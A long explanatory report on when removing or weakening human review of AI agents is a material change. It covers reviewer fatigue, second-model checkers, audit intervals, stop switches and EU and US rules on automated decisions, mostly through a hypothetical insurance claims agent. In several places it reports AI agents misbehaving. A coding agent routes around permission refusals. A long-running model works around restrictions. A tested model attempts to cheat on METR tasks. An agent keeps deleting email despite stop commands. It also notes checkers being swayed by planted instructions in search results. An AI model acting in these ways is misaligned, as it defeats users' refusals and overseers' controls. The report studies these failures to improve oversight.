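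Interviews help to explain why attention fades. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and just test the result.

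About 77% of the practitioners said they look more closely when an agent tries to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they catch a larger share of the most damaging errors than of errors overall, so removing review would do more harm than their overall catch rate suggests. But the study relies on self-reports from volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media. It shows how review decays but doesn't measure how many errors get through.

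An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Catch rates can hide this problem, because stopping an action prevents an error only if the agent doesn't achieve the same thing by another route.

Data from real use also suggest that people approve requests out of habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though this figure doesn't show what share of dangerous requests they catch. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, which is more telling. People seem to object more when they can judge a whole approach at once, although they may also reject plans because of taste rather than danger.

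A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission requests switched off, so the agent acts without the user's approval. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work for a long coding task, where users can see a mistake before it does much damage, but it would be of little use for a payment, which is complete before anyone can interrupt.

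An insurer can measure its own catch rate with the method Anthropic used on its testers. It could slip 100 deliberately wrong drafts into the handlers' normal work over a month and cancel any they approve. If the handlers catch 80, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%. This takes far less work than rechecking thousands of finished decisions to find the few remaining errors. IMDA also suggests monitoring how quickly reviewers respond, which can reveal approvals made too fast for the handler to have read the claim, such as four seconds for 12 pages.

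### MiDAS and Robodebt

MiDAS, a government computer system that predates AI agents, shows what can happen when an organisation removes human review from decisions that are often wrong. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used it to identify fraud and impose penalties. According to Government Technology, MiDAS operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the state had re-examined some of the fraud findings and judged 93% of those wrong.

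A fuller review by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The computer had raised the other 22,589 and referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

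The cases sent to investigators may have been different from the start, so human review may not explain the difference between 85% and 44%. The rule behind the accusations was also bad. Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454. It had originally averaged quarterly wage information in 72% of the reversed cases, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

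Averaging wages over a quarter can make an honest person look like a fraudster. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. The quarter's wages of $7,800, divided by 13 weeks, come to $600 a week, so the person appears to have earned $600 in each week of unemployment without reporting it. An investigator who sees only the average will not catch the computer's error.

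A rough calculation helps to separate the effect of the bad rule from the effect of removing review. Suppose MiDAS makes 100 accusations, 85 of them wrong, and investigators receive a similar mix. To reduce the share of wrong accusations to 44%, the investigators would have to keep the 15 correct accusations and drop about 73 of the wrong ones, leaving 12 wrong accusations out of 27. They would catch 86% of the wrong accusations, a higher rate than the claims handlers', yet almost half of the people they accused would be innocent. Removing the investigators would increase wrongful accusations about sevenfold, from 12 to 85. But a better rule that made only 10 wrong accusations would harm fewer people without review than the bad rule would with good review.

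Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading the annual income in their tax records evenly over the year. A student who worked only in the summer therefore appeared to have earned money while receiving benefits during term. Staff had previously investigated mismatches between tax records and reported income, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes years later. In 2023 a royal commission condemned the scheme as unfair and unlawful. Having an official approve each debt letter would have helped only if the official had checked the person's payslips.

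The same distinction matters before the insurer ends human review of its claims agent. If the agent follows a bad rule that the handlers also accept, as with the outdated policy wording, the insurer has to correct the rule whether or not the handlers continue to review the agent's work.

### A second model as the reviewer

An organisation can replace its human reviewer with another language model. Suppose the insurer has a second model check the claims agent's drafts, and this checker misses 20% of errors. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's, 2% × 20% = 0.4% of decisions will be wrong, or 40 a month. This is the same as with the handlers, and fatigue doesn't affect the checker.

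Independence means that the checker is as likely to catch the agent's mistakes as any others. But two language models may have learned from much the same text, and they may misread the same clause in the same way. Suppose half of the agent's 200 errors are of a kind that the checker also makes, and it catches none of those 100 and 80% of the rest. Then 100 + 20 = 120 errors take effect, three times the 40 that would if it caught 80% of them all. The insurer could easily overlook this if it tests the checker on mistakes that its staff invented, because the checker may catch 80% of those but only 40% of the agent's real mistakes.

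Anthropic's experiment provides some evidence that people and a model can make the same errors. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that it blocked but only 5% of those that it missed. As a result, 110 commands got past both, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands.

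Two language models may share more errors than a person and a model do, particularly if one reads the other's reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the model checking the agent's actions sees those actions and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't see the agent's search results, because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic gave the checker both the explanations and the search results, the checker performed worse on a test of dangerous actions. The insurer could similarly have its second model decide each claim from the documents before it sees the agent's draft.

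Withholding information from a checker can keep it from catching mistakes. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a server, Claude Code's checker can't verify whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. An insurance checker that didn't see the medical report couldn't verify that the agent had summarised it correctly.

The checker's miss rate depends heavily on the test. In that earlier report, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up proposed code as permission to overwrite the project's history. After later improvements, a red-teaming exercise with the safety company Apollo Research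 measured a miss rate of 7% on artificial attacks. The two tests used different actions, so the fall from 17% to 7% doesn't show how much the checker improved.

A checker that misses fewer dangerous actions also tends to block more harmless ones. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Its quick first stage, used alone, would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, the insurer's 9,800 correct drafts a month would produce about 39 false alarms with the full system, or about 830 with the first stage alone. Handlers who have to deal with 830 false alarms may start approving those by habit as well.

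Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged. Actions as harmful as damaging a live system, which the user hadn't explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This gives the experiment some support, but users chose their own mode, those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and another model graded the harm.

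### When removing review makes sense

There is a good case for removing some review. IMDA accepts that people cannot practically oversee every agent's work continuously at scale, since agents can produce more than people can read. Nispel argues in TechRadar that an approval can become "more of a click than a considered choice", and that people should spend their time judging outcomes. His company sells network automation, but the experiments support his claim about approvals. Anthropic warns that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

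Reviewers also cost money. Suppose a handler spends three minutes on each draft and costs the insurer $40 an hour. Checking 10,000 drafts a month then costs $20,000. At a catch rate of 80% and a mean loss of $150, the handlers prevent losses of $24,000, slightly more than they cost. At 10%, they prevent only $3,000 in losses. They break even at a catch rate of about 67%. If they are especially good at catching irreversible errors, as in the earlier example, they prevent losses of $50,000 and are well worth keeping. These figures exclude the harm to claimants whom the insurer wrongly refuses.

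The evidence for removing human review comes mostly from programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic acknowledges that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. Insurance claims are similarly hard to check, because no quick test shows whether a refusal was correct. Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

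Human review can be removed for some actions and kept for others, as in Dayos's three tiers of IT tickets. According to IMDA's case study, 60% of tickets need no engineer, but the employee who filed the ticket still confirms the agent's proposal or objects to it, and every two weeks a reviewer audits a selection of the agent's decisions and recorded reasons. Dayos says it saved $121,000 a year in software licences. This account is the company's own and includes no error rates.

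Dayos's division also shows how hard it is to decide which reviews to drop. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible and puts them among the tickets that need no engineer. If the agent mistakenly gives an employee access to a folder of salaries, the company can withdraw the access but can't undo what the employee has read. The employee who asked for the folder has little reason to report the mistake, and with audits every two weeks, it could stand for 14 days before anyone looks for it.

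The insurer could start with claims for delayed flights that pay a fixed $100. A program can check the delay against the airline's records, and a mistaken payment costs little. Removing human review would still be a material change, because the agent was approved on the assumption that a handler would read every draft, and some laws impose duties when decisions are made without meaningful human involvement. But the review of this change could be short if the insurer has measured how many errors the handlers catch in these claims. Without that figure, it can't tell whether they stop few of the agent's mistakes or most of them.

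## Greater speed and longer unattended work

The travel insurer can lose much of the protection its handlers provide, even if it keeps all of them, if the claims agent drafts decisions faster than they can read them or works longer before anyone checks its work. Managers may call either change "more autonomy", but that phrase covers four changes, which affect the loss formula differently.

| Change | Example for the claims agent | Term it moves first | What may follow |
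|---|---|---|---|
| More actions per hour | Drafts 3,330 decisions a day instead of 333 | Actions | The catch rate falls because handlers can't keep up |
| Longer runs without a person | Works through a week's claims before anyone looks | Catch rate | Early mistakes spoil later steps |
| More freedom to choose steps | Decides for itself which documents to check | Error rate | The mean loss rises if it chooses costlier steps |
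| More agents in parallel | Ten copies draft 333 decisions a day each | Actions | One flaw affects all ten copies at once |

A faster agent makes more mistakes only if it has more work to do. If the insurer still receives 10,000 claims a month, the number of mistakes stays the same, though the agent may finish the day's claims before anyone can interrupt it. The calculations below assume that the insurer takes over other companies' claims and receives ten times as many.

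### Speed and the audit interval

Suppose the insurer relies on a weekly audit to find systematic faults. At 333 claims a day, a fault that begins just after one audit affects about 2,330 claims before the next, or about 23,300 at ten times the speed. If faults begin at random times, the average number of affected claims is half of each figure.

To keep the exposure constant, the insurer has to shorten the audit interval in proportion to the increase in speed:

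new interval = old interval × (old rate ÷ new rate)

For a tenfold increase, the interval falls from seven days to 0.7 days, or about 17 hours.

If staff need another day after finding a fault to confirm it and halt the agent, the exposure at the old speed is 8 × 333, or about 2,660 claims. At the new speed, that day alone exposes 3,330 claims, so even continuous auditing can't restore the old figure. To do that, the insurer has to respond faster or limit the agent's speed.

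Auditors also need to read more. If they check 5% of finished decisions each day, they will still find a fault after about 25 spoiled decisions, as in the earlier example, because the sample grows with the volume. But the daily sample rises from 17 decisions to 167, which takes over eight hours to read at three minutes each. If the insurer keeps the sample at 17, the fault will spoil about 250 decisions before auditors find it.

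### When output outgrows review

The handlers who check drafts beforehand face the same problem. With ten times as many drafts and no extra staff, they have 18 seconds for each one instead of three minutes. Suppose they read one draft in ten properly, catch 80% of the errors in those and approve the rest unread. They then catch 8% of all errors, so 1,840 of the agent's 2,000 monthly errors take effect. The tenfold increase in volume raises the monthly loss from $6,000 to $276,000, which is 46 times as much.

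*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a smaller increase at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

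The company's total output grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the total number of pull requests was growing, these percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers also left written comments on more pull requests, up from 39 to about 65.

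He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. They caution that this measure misses defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and that developers chose when to start using AI. The study is therefore good evidence that faster production can reduce human review, but it doesn't establish what harm the lost review did.

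At this company, people were no less likely to review an AI-written pull request than a comparable one by the same author in the same month. The extra volume seems to have reduced scrutiny of everyone's code. In open-source AI projects, however, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code had no less difficulty keeping up.

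### Errors that compound

A longer run gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that it gets every step right in a 100-step run is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real agents depart from these assumptions.

Many agents correct some of their own mistakes. A coding agent can run a test, see it fail and repair the code. If it fixes nine out of ten mistakes, the uncorrected error rate drops to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. A claims agent is less able to catch its mistakes this way, because misreading an exclusion doesn't trigger an error.

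Errors also cluster. An agent could average 99% per step by failing at every step of one run in 100, perhaps because of a corrupted file, and completing the other 99 perfectly. Long runs can make individual steps less reliable. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so tests on short tasks may overstate their reliability. The 37% could therefore be too low or too high, and the insurer has to test complete runs of the length it plans to allow.

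### How long a task current models can complete

The best-known measurements are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

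METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

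Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR released an update in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

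A 12-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. It does not mean that the agent can safely work alone for 12 hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate would also be too low for paying claims. Retrying does not always help, because an agent can fail the same task every time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

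METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs and are scored automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter tasks in real work. The insurer should use success rates on its own claims, rather than a model's time horizon, to decide how often someone checks on its agent.

### OpenAI's long-running model

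A new model can lengthen unattended work even if nobody changes the agent's permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical restriction. This one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around the restriction.

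OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so the company paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so it is hard to say how well the monitor works.

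OpenAI monitors whole runs because a series of individually acceptable steps can produce a result that nobody would approve. Similarly, Huang writes that a log of human approvals could list 47 approved operations without showing where they lead. Earlier tests covered shorter runs, so a switch to much longer ones is material under the basis test even if every permission stays the same.

### A stop that works

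The Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her email noticed the problem as it happened and repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions ended only when she terminated the process by hand. A stop command in a chat is text that the model has to interpret, and the software may not deliver it until the current operation ends. Terminating the process doesn't depend on how the model responds.

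The time to detection therefore has to include the time needed to stop the agent. If an agent deletes five messages a second and its user needs two minutes to reach her computer, it deletes 600 more. The insurer could give its handlers a switch that cancels the agent's login in the claims database and the payment system. They should test the switch while the agent is running, because stopping it partway through a task can cause errors too. If the agent is stopped after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay again when it restarts.

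The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because it had no such stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its 2013 order against the firm. Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the new orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function did not register when customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. It made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at a rate of about 1,500 trades a second.

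Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any automatic control. During the trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

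The Knight case shows that at such speeds people have to stop a fault before they can diagnose it. An automatic limit on the account could have halted the trading within seconds, before anyone understood the cause. Knight's software followed fixed rules, so the case isn't evidence of how often AI agents fail.

### Material changes in trading rules

Financial regulators have dealt with fast automated systems for years, but they largely leave firms to decide which changes are material. The SEC's Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, covers exchanges and other central parts of the US securities markets. Each organisation it covers must write reasonable criteria for identifying material changes to its systems and report those changes every quarter. The SEC first proposed its own definition, which included changes that materially affect a system's capacity, resilience or security, but dropped it from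 the final rule.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have someone designated by senior management review any material change to their live trading systems before they make it. The depth of the review must be proportionate to the size of the change, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for what counts as material. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

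The insurer's approval could limit the agent's exposure to 2,700 claims processed between the start of a fault and a working stop. A higher speed, a longer audit interval or an extra copy of the agent would then be a material change if it pushed exposure above that limit. At the old speed, with a weekly audit and a day to respond, the agent stays just within the limit. Doubling the speed would exceed it unless the insurer also halved the total time to a stop.

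### Whether autonomy also raises impact

IMDA lists autonomy only among the factors that affect likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable and more likely to make a mistake. This classification works for an agent with a small action-space, which can't do much more damage however freely it plans.

Autonomy can also make mistakes more expensive when the agent has more powerful tools. Suppose the insurer first instructs the agent to recommend payment only after the final hospital bill arrives, then lets it decide when to recommend payment. The agent gets no more drafts wrong than before, and the handlers catch just as many. But some mistakes now lead to early payments that the insurer can't recover. If irreversible errors rise from 4 to 8, the monthly loss rises to $11,200, the same as when handlers checked the hard drafts carelessly.

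Longer runs can also leave more work to undo after a mistake, even when the mistake is no more likely. If an agent misreads the date of an accident at step 10 and a person checks its work at step 20, at most ten later steps rely on the wrong date. If nobody checks until step 100, up to 90 do.

IMDA recognises part of this elsewhere in its framework, warning that a mistake can grow as it passes through later steps. An organisation that scores risk from IMDA's list should also count autonomy under impact when the agent can take damaging actions or its later steps build on earlier ones. Otherwise, a long unattended run could get the same impact score as a short supervised one.

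Letting an agent work unattended can still be a minor change. If the claims agent drafts overnight and handlers still have time to read every draft in the morning, a fault may waste a night's drafts, but no draft takes effect before a person has seen it.

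## Use in legally regulated decisions

An agent's role also changes when someone uses its output for a different kind of decision. A retailer's agent that matches bank statements with invoices could use the same documents and tools to judge whether a customer can afford credit. Its permissions, speed and human reviewers may all stay the same, but the new task is a regulated decision, meaning a decision about a person that carries specific legal duties. Decisions in credit, employment and health care often carry such duties.

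Nannini and colleagues mapped common kinds of agent to EU law and found that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect. Architecture mattered little, since most of the agents are built in much the same way. In their mapping, an agent that processes invoices mainly raises data protection issues, but it becomes "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act if it assesses a person's creditworthiness.

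### Harm to the person and breach of the law

An error in a regulated decision usually harms the person more than other errors do, and it may also break the law. Suppose the travel insurer had approved its claims agent only for lost baggage, at 1,000 claims a month. With the usual 2% error rate and 80% catch rate, 4 errors take effect each month and cost $600 in total. The insurer then has the agent draft decisions on whether a medical treatment was necessary. At the same volume and rates, 4 errors a month still take effect, but a patient whose claim is wrongly refused may have to pay for an operation or go without it. At an average of $5,000 per error, the harm comes to $20,000 a month.

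Breaches of legal duties don't depend on the error rate. Suppose the law requires every refusal to explain how to appeal, and the agent's letters leave this out. If the insurer refuses 300 claims in a month, it breaks the law 300 times, even though nearly all the refusals may be correct. Handlers who check only whether each refusal is justified won't notice. Sending corrected letters at $40 each would cost $12,000. The loss formula therefore needs another term:

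expected loss = (uncaught errors × mean loss per error) + (decisions in breach × mean cost per breach)

Large fines don't fit this average well and are better listed separately, like a leak of medical records. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of its rules on automated decisions.

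### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose, so a system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefits is high-risk even if an official makes every decision.

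Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it does no more than one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improve the result of work a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

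The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their health, reliability or finances. The Commission also reads the four conditions narrowly. A system that gives a case handler general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, can count as preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in a particular case can't. The claims agent's drafts include a recommendation, so it wouldn't qualify for the exemption if its use were on the list.

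The Commission treats several agents as a single system when their joint output materially influences the decision, so a company can't avoid the rules by having one agent extract facts, another score the case and a third write the letter.

These guidelines are still a draft. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them and that even the final version won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

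### How a user becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, usually the company that develops a system or has it developed. Under Article 25, another company takes over these duties if it changes the purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, if the insurer buys a general-purpose assistant for writing emails and then uses it to sift job applications, it becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though it hasn't altered any software. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) adds that a company can also become a provider by creating its own agent for a high-risk purpose.

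A provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. A company that only uses a high-risk system has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. Data Protection Report warns that the documentation is harder to produce after development. This is a particular problem after a change of purpose, because the insurer may know little about how the assistant was built. Article 25 requires the original provider to supply information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

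Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the deadline for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Under the Act, systems already in use before the deadline generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An organisation that relies on this exception needs a record of its system's design at the deadline to show that any later change was minor.

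### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision is based on health data, the company also needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

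A company can't always avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited that option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had produced the score.

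The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor. The reasoning seems to extend to an agent whose recommendations an employee of the same company routinely accepts, though the judgment didn't rule on that situation.

Even careful handlers accept nearly all the claims agent's drafts when most are correct, so a high rate of agreement isn't enough to show that they have stopped deciding. The insurer would get better evidence from the deliberately wrong drafts it uses to measure its catch rate, because if handlers accept those too, the agent is making the decisions in practice.

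### California's tests for a human reviewer

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, has set out what human involvement requires. Its regulations apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making in a "significant decision", which covers areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A human reviewer takes the technology outside these rules only if the reviewer:

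- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it in the decision
- analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An employee who approves a recommendation without opening the file fails the second condition. A junior clerk who has to follow the recommendation fails the third, even if they read the file carefully. By 1 January 2027, businesses must tell people beforehand that they use the technology, explain on request how it worked in their case, and usually offer a way to opt out or to appeal to a person. The agency first proposed that businesses' risk assessments also evaluate the need for human involvement, but CPPA records that it removed this requirement.

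California has stricter rules for firing and disciplining employees. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* describes a law, signed on 30 September 2026, that from 1 July 2027 forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer "primarily relies" on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer can't use an output that the person fails to corroborate or finds misleading. It must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system.

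The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts may have to. Suppose an agent reports that a warehouse worker falsified 12 delivery records, and a manager fires the worker after checking two of them. The manager has corroborated some of the report, but it's hard to say whether that was enough. The duty to corroborate still requires more than simple approval, because the manager has to look at evidence beyond the agent's conclusion.

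### Colorado and the US banks

Colorado repealed its broad AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the state's attorney general must adopt rules on the required disclosures by the same date.

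Colorado's law appears to cover some systems that California's privacy rules leave out, because a technology can influence a decision that a person makes. If a lender's employee properly analyses an agent's recommendation and then follows it, the decision meets California's test for human involvement, but the agent may still have materially influenced the outcome. A company operating in both states therefore can't assume that one review process will have the same legal effect in both.

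US banks have less guidance on agents than on older statistical models. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, the quantitative methods banks use for tasks such as estimating credit losses. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the regulators expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

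A bank that replaces a conventional credit-scoring model with an agent moves from a system the guidance covers to one it excludes, even though the decision is the same and the agent may be harder to validate. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers have been left to work out how to handle agents themselves. But the exclusion doesn't affect other laws. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that refuses someone a loan still has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whichever system it used.

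### Two lawsuits about who decided

In 2023, patients' families sued the US health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer used the program's predictions in place of doctors' judgement to refuse care to elderly patients. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

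The complaint alleges that about 90% of refusals were reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The insurer's policy documents had described clinical staff and doctors as making the decisions. The judge ruled on whether the families had a valid legal claim and made no finding on whether the program had replaced doctors. The case is still relevant when an agent's role changes, because an organisation may already have promised its customers that people will make the decisions.

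The other lawsuit concerns hiring. Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from the software company Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. Workday denies this and argues that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a representative. In May 2025, it allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling found that the tools discriminate, but they show that a software supplier may have to defend a discrimination claim even when another company formally made the decision.

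### From lost baggage to medical necessity

Suppose the insurer sells policies in the EU and California. The table compares the claims agent's original use with two versions of its new use. The table's conclusions are interpretations, and some depend on how the insurer's policies are classified.

| Rule | Lost baggage, handler decides | Medical necessity, handler decides | Medical necessity, agent decides |
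|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, private policy | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| EU AI Act, public health benefits | Not relevant | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 | Does not apply if the handler really decides | Does not apply if the handler really decides | Applies, with stricter conditions for health data |
| California's privacy rules | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded |
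| California's law on medical-necessity reviews | Does not apply | Requires a licensed clinician, if the policy is covered | Prohibited, if the policy is covered |

The first row is the most surprising result, because Annex III mentions insurance only for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance, and deciding a claim is neither. Even this entry isn't fully settled. Hadjistyllis (2026), writing for Europe's actuaries in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, says the Commission's guidelines will decide how the Act treats pricing models. If the agent's medical findings later affected the price of a customer's health policy, the insurer would have to recheck the entry.

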